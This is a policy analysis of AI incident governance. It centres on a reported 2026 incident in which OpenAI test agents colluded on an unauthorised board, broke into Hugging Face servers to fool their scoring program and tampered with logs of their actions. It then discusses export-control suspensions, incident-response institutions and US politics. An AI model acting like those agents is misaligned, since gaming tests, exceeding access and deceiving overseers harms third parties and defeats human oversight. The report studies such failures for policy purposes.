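| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A third alert, about OpenAI's own network, starts a wider investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
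| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the experimental model and its relatives |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and outside investigators publish theirs |

OpenAI discovered its part in the attack nine days after the break-in began and a week after it ended. By then the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The outside investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they found about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers to their test. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so they could fool it into accepting those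 answers. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that the effort was pointless, because OpenAI's scoring program did not make the check that worried them.

### Who acted, and under what duty

OpenAI's systems raised an alert two weeks before the break-in, but nobody who understood it had both the authority and a reason to stop the tests for good. An internal team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who handled the 5 July alert did not know about the board. No American law specified when they had to stop a test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response. In late August the company was still reviewing how its staff had detected and handled the problem.

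Hugging Face stopped the attack because its own systems were the target. It also told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, although companies in the United States generally don't have to report a cyberattack to the police. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, which relays a Reuters report, says Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before hearing from OpenAI about the attack. OpenAI disputes parts of that report but hasn't said which.

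Working out who was responsible required evidence from both companies. OpenAI found that its agents had stolen Hugging Face passwords and keys, some of which Hugging Face had already replaced after the attack. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own records. The two companies had been in touch since 17 July, but neither yet knew that the other had the evidence it was missing, and no public body had the job of comparing what they had found.

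OpenAI then told Hugging Face and the public. It had good reasons to, since Hugging Face was likely to trace the attack eventually, but American law may not have required it. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, conclude that state laws on AI incidents arguably did not require a report. Nobody was hurt, so only the clause on models that deceive their developer could apply. They wrote in July, before the investigators found that agents had tampered with records of their own actions. That finding makes deception easier to prove, but a regulator would still have to show that the deception revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

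European law probably gave OpenAI a stronger reason to report. Commission officials said that OpenAI informed them before going public, as did Anthropic, which had found similar incidents of its own (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the breach but may not cover future breaches.

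Other lawyers doubt that the Act applied. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, but not tests in real-world conditions. A Commission official argued that the Act can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. The Commission judged the companies' voluntary accounts inadequate and demanded more information. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, describes the inquiry in mid-October, and Hardwareluxx reports that it had so far led to no finding of a violation and no penalty. OpenAI did not file a formal report with the AI Office about a separate incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The office already knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI.

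Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation. There is no sign that any government ordered OpenAI to do anything during the attack or its containment. OpenAI decided which tests to stop and which models to isolate, and it finished shutting down the affected models nine days after it identified the source of the attack.

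### How far the outside investigation could go

OpenAI also decided what outsiders could investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes three investigators who worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They received about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' reasoning. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what their report noted.

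OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that the models broke in to steal solutions to the test. The investigators, who had the time and the records to look further, later found that the models were trying more to deceive the scoring program than to steal solutions. So hiding the solutions better would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt 2026) notes that OpenAI set the period to examine as 7 to 13 July. This left out the sightings in May and the decision on 27 June to let the test continue, which are among the most important facts for judging how the company was run. OpenAI's own report covers those events but omits the exact instructions it gave the agents, which an official investigator could have demanded. Arnold and Llerena want to know what those instructions were because they would help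 to show whether the behaviour arose from unusual pressure or could easily happen again.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive applied even to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the directive gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way around the models' safeguards. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that Amazon and other companies had raised the alarm.

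CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But Tech Policy Press explains that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably screen its users by nationality. Its older models stayed available (Fortune, 2026).

About two weeks later, the government let Mythos 5 return to around 100 American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the version for the general public, remained restricted (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). On 30 June, after 18 days, the department lifted the controls on both. By then Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models.

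The government therefore had a way to act quickly against a model on sale. But export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, and if a trick could get round the models' safeguards, an American criminal could use it as easily as a foreign one. Some of the people who lost access had been using Mythos 5 to find and fix weaknesses in essential services, so an order meant to reduce the risk of attack also weakened defences.

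The decision may still have been right. If officials had good evidence that the trick would help someone attack hospitals within days, losing two models for two or three weeks would have been a small harm by comparison. The public can't judge whether it was right, because the government has not explained how serious it thought the danger was.

### What a narrower order would have needed

A more precise response would have begun with officials telling Anthropic about the weakness, perhaps by describing it in confidence to a few engineers who could look for a fix. An expert body such as CAISI would also have had to reproduce the trick quickly and measure how much harm it made possible, and officials would have had to listen to that body.

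The government could then have limited the order to the dangerous use. If Anthropic could reliably block hacking requests, it might have done so and left the models available for other work. If not, the order could have restricted access to organisations whose identity Anthropic had checked. Mythos 5 returned after two weeks under roughly that restriction, and the order could have started with it if Anthropic and the government had agreed on a list of defenders in advance.

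Checking nationality would be much harder. Anthropic would need documents from ordinary users, and businesses that built products on its models would have to check their staff and customers too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they now need such checks. The checks would create a large store of passport details that hackers would want to steal, and they still would not stop an American from misusing the model.

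The legal power would have to be more flexible as well. An official might order a repair, restrict one function or suspend a model for a few days. The official might have to give written reasons for each order, and persuade a judge before extending a suspension. American aviation regulators already have a similar range of measures, but an order that is too narrow can be more dangerous than one that is too broad. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the regulators told airlines to revise the flight manual. They grounded the aircraft only after a second crash in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

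### Who holds each job

The two cases involved different powers. The order on foreign access would have done little in July, because the agents were running on OpenAI's own computers and had no customers. The table shows who would do each job if a dangerous agent escaped today, including CISA, the American agency that protects civilian networks and critical infrastructure, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

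| Job | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting an escaped agent | The developer or the victim | The developer or the victim | The developer or the victim |
| Ordering a shutdown | Commerce can restrict foreign access; no clear power over a model under test | The Commission can restrict or recall models on the EU market | No standing power over AI models |
| Connecting companies and governments | FBI and CISA for cyberattacks; the Super Intelligence Force for developers | The AI Office for developers; national cyber teams for victims | NCSC for cyberattacks; AISI for developers |
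| Restoring services | Owners, with help from CISA | Owners, with help from national cyber teams | Owners, with help from the NCSC |
| Independent investigation | Nobody with a standing duty | ENISA can review major cyber incidents on request; nobody specifically for AI | Nobody with a standing duty |

Existing institutions are best prepared to restore services, because a hospital with broken computers needs much the same help whether a person or an AI agent broke them. Detection is the most dangerous gap, because a developer can see what its agents are doing but may not recognise an attack, while a victim may recognise the attack without knowing where it came from.

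The EU has the clearest authority to stop a system, but the dispute over Hugging Face shows how uncertain that authority becomes during testing. In Britain, ministers could make temporary emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 if an event threatened serious damage and existing laws were inadequate. They did not use that power even in the COVID-19 pandemic, and British regulations could not easily stop a computer in California. An American president might try to use a 1934 law that allows control of communications facilities during war or a threat of war, but a court might have to decide in the middle of the emergency whether that law covers an AI company's data centre.

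Companies talk to governments mainly because they choose to, and the channel between Washington and Beijing depends on that too.

### Plans and exercises

Governments have practised for some kinds of AI emergency. In June 2024 CISA ran the first US federal tabletop exercise on an AI security incident, in which more than 50 experts from government and industry talked through their responses to an invented attack. CISA held a second exercise that September and published a guide to sharing information in January 2025. The guide is voluntary, deals mainly with attacks that target or use AI systems, and does not settle who could order a developer to stop its own agents.

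The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for government response plans to cover AI and for a centre where companies could share information about AI threats. The EU revised its plan for large cyber crises the same year. Britain's 2023 National Risk Register classed AI as a chronic risk, one that causes harm over a long period, separate from the sudden emergencies for which it described a response. Such plans help when an AI-assisted attack brings down a power grid, but much less in the hours before, when someone must decide whether a developer's AI agent is dangerous enough to switch off. Few of the countries in the World Internet Conference's survey seem ready to manage that decision across borders.

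*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and research to rank ways of improving AI security. The experts ranked systems for sharing information about incidents second for importance. They ranked response plans third for value for money but outside the top ten for importance. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that could profit from its recommendations, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias.

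A useful exercise could replay the events of July with different choices. On 27 June, the players would see only the first alert and decide whether to stop the test and whom to tell. Hugging Face's security team would receive its own clues in another room. The exercise would show how long the two groups took to realise that they were dealing with the same agents, and whether any official had the authority to act.

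### Computer emergency teams

Computer emergency teams were created after a similar surprise. In November 1988 a program by a graduate student, Robert Morris, spread through thousands of machines on the early internet and slowed many to a halt. Administrators struggled to share what they knew, partly because some had disconnected their networks to keep the program out. Within weeks the US Defense Department funded a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and many countries later set up their own.

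Organisations can report an attack or a software flaw to such a team at any hour. The team judges how urgent the report is and contacts the software's maker. It usually keeps the details confidential until a fix is ready, then warns everyone who uses the software. Teams in different countries know one another, so they can share warnings directly instead of going through diplomats.

Much of this would work for AI. If a trusted team had received reports from both OpenAI and Hugging Face in July, it could have compared them without revealing either company's secrets to the other, and asked other developers to check their tests. According to Hardwareluxx, Anthropic later did such a check on its own, reviewing more than 140,000 test runs and finding three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems.

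A software company can often fix a flaw by changing a few lines of code and sending out an update, but no such patch can remove an AI agent's tendency to cheat. The developer would have to retrain the model, then check whether the tendency is gone or the model has learned to hide it. An emergency team would need the developer to keep the model switched off in the meantime, but most such teams can only advise.

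### Air accident investigators

Air accident investigators arrive later and have stronger powers. International rules require the country where an aircraft crashes to start an investigation, and the countries that built, registered and operated it can send representatives. The investigation's purpose is to prevent another accident, and it is separate from any attempt to assign blame or liability. Investigators normally issue a preliminary report within 30 days, but a full one often takes more than a year.

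In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board is independent of the regulator that approves aircraft and can demand records and testimony. The manufacturer and the airline supply engineers, since they know the aircraft best, but the board decides what to examine and writes the conclusions. Lawyers can't use its findings on the cause as evidence in a claim for damages, which makes companies somewhat less afraid to be candid. The board can recommend changes, but only regulators can enforce them.

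The Hugging Face investigation already had some of these features. OpenAI's staff explained their systems, outsiders drew their own conclusions, and the report came out 44 days after the break-in ended. But the outsiders had no power to choose the scope or demand evidence. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log agents' misbehaviour and have independent researchers investigate the worst cases, or at least review the findings. Without a law requiring this, the least cooperative company could decline.

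AI investigators would also have an advantage over aviation investigators, who can't crash the same aircraft again. They could run the same model through the same task hundreds of times, changing one condition at a time. They would need the model for this, so a law should stop developers from deleting it. OpenAI contained the danger and preserved the evidence after the attack by locking away the model's weights. Investigators would have to run the experiment on isolated computers, and they could not assume that a model would behave the same way once it recognised it was being tested.

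The United States set up a similar board for major cyberattacks, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in 2022. The board had no power to compel testimony, but in 2024 it published a scathing report on security failures at Microsoft. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies. Members of an AI board would need legal protection from such a dismissal, because their most useful reports could embarrass the government as well as a company.

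### Models that nobody can recall

An emergency order to shut down an AI model works only if the people who hold copies of it obey. OpenAI could shut down its experimental model because it held the only known copies, but thousands of people may hold copies of an open-weight model.

Officials could still slow the spread. Websites such as Hugging Face could stop offering the model, and cloud companies could refuse to run it. These measures would work better against a very large model, which needs expensive computers, than against one that runs on a single machine. But people who already had a copy could pass it on, and those with criminal plans would have the least reason to delete theirs.

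In 2009, companies, researchers and the organisations that manage internet addresses worked together against the Conficker worm, blocking many of the addresses its creators could use to send it commands. This mostly cut the creators off, but nobody could recall the worm, which stayed on millions of computers for years. A similar effort might disrupt stolen or escaped AI agents that depend on a shared server, but it would not stop someone running an open model at home.

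For open models, most of the emergency work has to happen before release. If open models trail the best closed ones by four to six months, governments have roughly that long to prepare after a dangerous ability is found in a closed model. They could use those months to repair hospital networks and check that companies selling synthetic DNA screen their orders. Open models can also help with defence, and Hugging Face used its own to reconstruct the July attack.

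### Are existing cyber agencies enough?

Cyber agencies already have staff on duty at night, secure lines to other countries and years of practice with cross-border attacks. The break-in at Hugging Face was a cyberattack, and ordinary security work stopped it. A separate AI agency would compete for the same scarce specialists, and a company under attack might waste time deciding which agency to call. These are good reasons to let the NCSC, CISA and their European counterparts handle the first report.

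But those agencies mostly help the victim, while the July attack came from a developer that didn't know it was attacking anyone. Stopping it for good required finding the agents, reading their reasoning and deciding which related models might behave the same way. A cyber agency has little experience with those tasks and usually has no right to enter a developer's premises. Fixing the software flaws that the agents used would not have changed how OpenAI trained the agents.

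A government could solve much of this by giving its cyber agency a small AI team and a limited legal power to stop a dangerous system. In Britain, AISI and the NCSC already work together, but neither has such a power. The agency would also need a link to public health authorities. If a model had helped someone release a pathogen, the first sign would probably be an unusual cluster of patients, and their doctors would have no reason to call a cyber agency.

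## Why the institutions have not been built

One fairly short law could give a cyber agency an AI team and the power to stop a dangerous system, but neither Britain nor the United States has passed one. People who want new institutions variously blame weak evidence, competition, the concentration of expertise in AI companies, countries that leave the work to others, or organised opposition. Some who don't want them argue that governments are right to wait, because any institution they built now would be the wrong one.

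### How long it took in other fields

New technologies have often gone without a regulator for years. The table shows the time from a harm that alarmed the public to a working body or power. For the two AI rows, the time is counted from when a government proposed funding or a law.

| Field | Start | Working body or power | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security, US | Morris worm, November 1988 | Coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University | A few weeks |
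| Medicines, US | More than 100 deaths from one liquid medicine, autumn 1937 | Safety review before sale, June 1938 | Under a year |
| Nuclear energy, US | Hiroshima, August 1945 | Atomic Energy Commission, January 1947 | 17 months |
| Nuclear energy, worldwide | Hiroshima, August 1945 | IAEA, 1957 | 12 years |
| Aviation, US | First death of an aeroplane passenger, September 1908 | Federal regulator, 1926 | Almost 18 years |
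| AI, UK | Money for a task force, April 2023 | AI Safety Institute (now AISI), November 2023 | 7 months |
| AI, EU | Proposal for the AI Act, April 2021 | Enforcement against general-purpose models, August 2026 | 5 years and 3 months |

Congress was slower to regulate medicines than the table suggests. Dangerous remedies had killed people for generations, and a bill to strengthen the drug laws had been stuck since 1933. Then a company dissolved a new antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it without testing its safety. No law required such a test. The mixture killed people, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize it only because the label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. After these deaths, Congress passed the bill with a new requirement that companies show a drug to be safe before selling it. American officials were in a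 position similar to the FDA's in June 2026, when they used export controls to suspend two of Anthropic's models.

The fast cases had something to build on. The FDA and most of the new law's text already existed. The Atomic Energy Commission took over laboratories and factories that the state already owned, so there was no private nuclear industry to object. Britain's institute grew out of a task force with £100 million, and the prime minister could set it up without legislation. The computer emergency centre needed only money from the Defense Department. Neither the British institute nor the emergency centre could give orders to a company, which is partly why nobody fought them.

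American aviation took much longer, although by the 1920s many manufacturers wanted a regulator because crashes frightened customers away. The EU had to get its governments and Parliament to agree on binding rules for AI in almost every industry. ChatGPT appeared halfway through the negotiations, and negotiators had to add rules for general-purpose models. A government that wants binding power over frontier AI has to impose it on companies that are already rich and established, so the EU's experience is a better guide than the British institute's.

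### Weak evidence

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut their models down. One of his objections was that the bill did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He asked a group of experts for such an analysis, received their report in June 2025, and that September signed SB 53, which requires disclosure and incident reports but no audits. The evidence dilemma explains this case well, since Newsom acted after getting the kind of evidence he had said was missing.

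A lack of known harm does not explain why the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, since the Dutch benefits scandal had already shown the damage a faulty scoring system can do.

Better evidence did not lead to a federal law in the United States after the attack on Hugging Face either. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported in late September that Congress was unlikely to act before the elections. The only measure with a plausible chance of passing was a fairly weak attempt to control the costs that AI's demand for power imposes on electricity customers. Weak evidence therefore explains inaction on biological weapons, where the only large trial was inconclusive, better than it explains inaction on agents that break into other companies.

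### Competition between companies and countries

A developer that delays a model for safety loses customers to one that doesn't, and Anthropic gave roughly this reason for dropping its pledge to pause. Governments make the same argument about each other. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and the administration argued that a single national framework was necessary to keep pace with China, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026).

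Competition between companies can't explain the lack of a national law, which would bind them all. The argument about China could, but it is less convincing because the administration has applied it inconsistently. In the same month as the order on state laws, the administration agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. The agreement followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had yet shipped. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep China dependent on American technology. Even so, a government whose main fear was losing the race to China would be unlikely to sell it the chips.

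### Expertise and pay

The highest salary on the main American federal pay scale is just under $200,000. In 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. One such bonus would fund the American government's AI testing centre for at least six years. The centre has also had a quick succession of directors, which has not helped recruitment. An agency that can't hire people who understand frontier models has to believe what developers tell it.

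Britain faced the same market and still recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to AISI. It could not match the companies' pay but could offer unusual access to unreleased models and direct contact with ministers. The difference between the two countries seems to come more from political choice than from a shortage of experts.

Many of the missing institutions need few experts. A duty to report break-ins, for example, requires an official on call, who doesn't need to know how to train a model. A shortage of experts limits how good tests and investigations can be, but it can't explain why there is no federal duty to report.

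### Leaving it to other countries

Safety research and testing are partly public goods, meaning that countries benefit from them whether or not they pay. Suppose a testing institute costs $90 million a year, about what Britain spends on AISI, and prevents $30 million of harm a year in each of ten countries. Together the countries avoid $300 million of harm, more than three times the cost. But any country that paid for the institute alone would lose $60 million, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay.

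The United States partly fits this pattern, since it spends much less than Britain and Americans benefit when AISI finds weaknesses in American models. Britain doesn't fit it at all. The theory predicts that Britain would leave testing to the United States, because British developers released just one notable model last year.

The free-riding theory also assumes that no single country gains enough to pay for an institution alone, which is doubtful for an economy as large as that of the United States. In 2024 a ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical payments, cost its owner about $3 billion. Preventing one such attack would save enough to fund an institute like AISI for more than 30 years. Free-riding better explains the lack of international inspectors, whose work would protect every country but mainly restrict the two with the most AI developers.

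### Federal bills and state laws

Organised opposition has been most visible in the United States, where much of the fight has been over whether Congress should override, or "preempt", state AI laws. Technology companies say 50 different sets of rules would slow them down.

Supporters of preemption have not yet persuaded Congress. In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz and others failed to attach it to a budget law and then to the annual defence bill (Roll Call, *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard*, 2026). Senators rejected a broad version by 99 votes to 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank, summed up the main objection as "you can't preempt something with nothing".

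Trump's order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to sue states over "burdensome" AI laws and the Commerce Department to list such laws within 90 days. It also directed agencies to consider withholding some federal grants from states that had them. But only Congress can preempt state law, and governors of both parties objected. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* found in May 2026 that the Justice Department had set up its task force but the Commerce Department's list had stalled. The White House's National AI Policy Framework, published in March, was four pages long and imposed no obligations.

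A bipartisan House proposal in June would have put existing federal AI programmes into law while blocking state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). According to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), the preemption covered state laws on AI development, a subject on which Congress had passed almost nothing.

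Bills that would create federal duties have not become law either. The FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports and outside verification, still had not had a hearing in September. Delo notes that a separate bill on incident reporting had also stalled. Since the elections, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

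Opposition has delayed federal law but has not removed state law. California and New York both passed their acts while federal policymakers argued over whether to stop them.

### Money in the 2026 elections

The AI industry copied a method from cryptocurrency companies, whose super PAC, Fairshake, had spent heavily in 2024. A super PAC can spend unlimited money on elections as long as it does not coordinate with a candidate's campaign. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, an AI industry super PAC that wants light federal rules, raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. The group's backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

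Supporters of stricter AI rules also had plenty of money. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that one such group, Public First, which is partly funded by Anthropic, spent more than $63 million, while the opposing group, Leading the Future, spent at least $54 million. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won seats in Congress, compared with at least 41 of Leading the Future's 48. Leading the Future had a higher win rate mainly because it backed many candidates in safe seats.

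Public First and Leading the Future had their biggest direct contest in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Whatever the reason for his defeat, other politicians may have concluded that writing an AI law is risky.

By autumn the industry's support had become a liability. HR NEWS, citing an Intercept analysis, reports that the two networks put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. One exception was the South Carolina race, in which Republican senator Darline Graham lost a heavily Republican state despite more than $4 million from groups linked to Leading the Future.

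The super PACs account for only part of the industry's money. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, put the total contributions of Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz at $116 million and those of Brockman and his wife at $50 million, mostly for Republicans. These donors also care about other issues, so not all of this money can be counted as spending against AI rules.

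In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and more than half said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Other polls found that voters did not rank AI among their most important issues. Industry money may explain why some legislators stayed quiet before November, but it did not produce a Congress friendly to the industry.

### What the November elections changed

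Democrats won both chambers of the Congress that begins in January 2027. By 4 December they had 260 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives, with two races undecided (Lee, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*, TIME, 2026). They gained nine seats in the Senate and will hold 56 of the 100 (Associated Press, *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats*, 2026).

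The table shows how many Republicans would have to join them if every member voted and every Democrat supported the bill.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |

A filibuster lets a minority of senators block a bill by prolonging debate. It seems possible that four Republicans would vote to end one on an AI bill, since several, including Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, have pushed for AI rules themselves. Overriding a veto would be much harder, because 11 Republicans in the Senate and 30 in the House would have to defy their own president. Trump said before the election that he would "become Mr. Veto" and then "probably make deals", according to NPR's *Democrats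 win full control of Congress* (2026).

Congress can take some steps without Trump's goodwill. A committee can make executives testify under oath about unpublished safety tests, and senators can refuse to confirm an official. Trump also has little room to veto the bills that fund the government and the armed forces. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, who wants much stricter limits on AI, suggests using these bills to give the American testing centre a proper budget. He also thinks narrower measures, such as whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports, might attract the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, while a licensing law would not.

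Democrats may spend their time on issues other than AI. The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) reports that their plan for the first 100 days centres on living costs and scrutiny of the administration. They also disagree about who should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special AI committee, but according to Lau, Frame and colleagues, some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own areas of responsibility. Those leaders have reason to oppose the committee even without industry funding.

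State governments may act before the federal government. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states. A new state law doesn't need the president's signature, though it can't cover a developer's tests as effectively as a federal law.

### The case for waiting

People who defend the absence of new institutions argue that early ones lock in early mistakes. Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission, for example, the job of both promoting and regulating nuclear power, and critics came to believe that it put promotion first. Congress did not vote to abolish the commission and give safety to a separate regulator until 28 years after the founding law. The EU's AI Office already has a similar mix of duties, with some staff promoting AI and others enforcing the law.

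The EU's first draft of the AI Act supports the same argument. The Commission wrote it around specific uses of AI, such as hiring or credit scoring, and said little about general-purpose models. If the draft had become law at once, legislators would have had to start amending it within two years.

American drug regulation shows why it can be better to start with an imperfect institution than to wait. The 1938 law required companies to show that a drug was safe but not that it worked. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an examiner at the FDA, refused to approve it because she found the evidence of safety inadequate. The drug caused severe birth defects in an estimated 10,000 children worldwide, but her refusal kept it off the American market and prevented most of the harm there. Congress built on the existing law in 1962 by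 strengthening it.

There are fairly strong reasons to delay writing detailed technical rules, which go out of date, and creating an agency with conflicting duties. There is little reason to delay collecting incident reports and preserving logs, because anyone designing a better institution later would need that information.

### Does it take a crisis?

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that rapid progress towards global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore.

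The Soviet Union did not announce the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 until Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires states to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. They acted quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and had published guidelines on the subject the year before. An AI incident channel is meant to serve roughly the same purpose as the convention.

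A disaster does not always lead governments to build institutions quickly. COVID-19 killed millions of people, but member states of the World Health Organization did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began. They left the rules on sharing dangerous pathogens and the benefits of research on them for a later annex. Governments blamed one another for the outbreak and argued over who would pay.

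Governments can also act before a threat causes mass casualties. In 1987 they agreed to limit the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. That discovery was alarming, but the worst effects were still to come. The agreement was easier to reach because a few companies made most of the chemicals and could develop substitutes. Developers of frontier AI have no substitute they could switch to at a similarly low cost.

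A crisis thus makes governments willing to act, but what they can do quickly depends on what somebody prepared beforehand. Wiblin thinks it will probably take another shock at least as great as the Hugging Face attack to win Trump over or produce a veto-proof majority. He wants supporters to draft good laws now, because after a disaster the public may be furious and most legislators dealing with AI will know little about it. His advice makes sense even for people who doubt his forecast, though drafting laws won't help if the first disaster is irreversible.

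### What governments have created since July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face was a small crisis of this kind, with wide publicity and no deaths. The table lists the main things governments created or put into force in the following months, along with three rules that took effect under older plans. "Unfunded" means no separate budget is public.

| Measure | Binding or voluntary | Funding |
|---|---|---|
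| Chinese rules on human-like chatbots, July | Binding | Funded through existing regulators |
| EU enforcement against general-purpose models, August | Binding | Funded from the Commission's budget |
| US framework for testing before release, August | Voluntary | Unfunded; existing agencies do the work |
| White House Accord, September | Voluntary | Companies pay |
| US-China incident channel, September | Voluntary | Unfunded |
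| Super Intelligence Force, October | Voluntary for developers | Unfunded |
| Paris Call, November | Voluntary | Unfunded |
| US limits on renting restricted chips abroad, November | Binding | Funded through the Commerce Department |
| AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, November | Voluntary | Unfunded |
| EU ban on AI undressing tools, December | Binding | Uneven; some countries have no regulator yet |

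None of the binding measures responds to the attack. The Chinese and European rules were already in progress, and the American chip rule deals with China's access to computing power. The measures that followed the attack came quickly but rely on cooperation. The Accord, for example, doesn't require companies to tell a regulator about an incident. The new caucus, which has more than two dozen members from both parties, wants to investigate failures of AI systems quickly and advise Congress, but it can't demand a company's records.

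Five months may be too short for a fair test. Congress took about eight months to pass a law after the medicine deaths of 1937, and at that pace a law prompted by the Hugging Face attack would pass around March 2027. Congress has a draft to work from, as it did then. But President Roosevelt signed the 1938 law, and the new Congress would need either Trump's signature or at least 41 Republican votes to override his veto.
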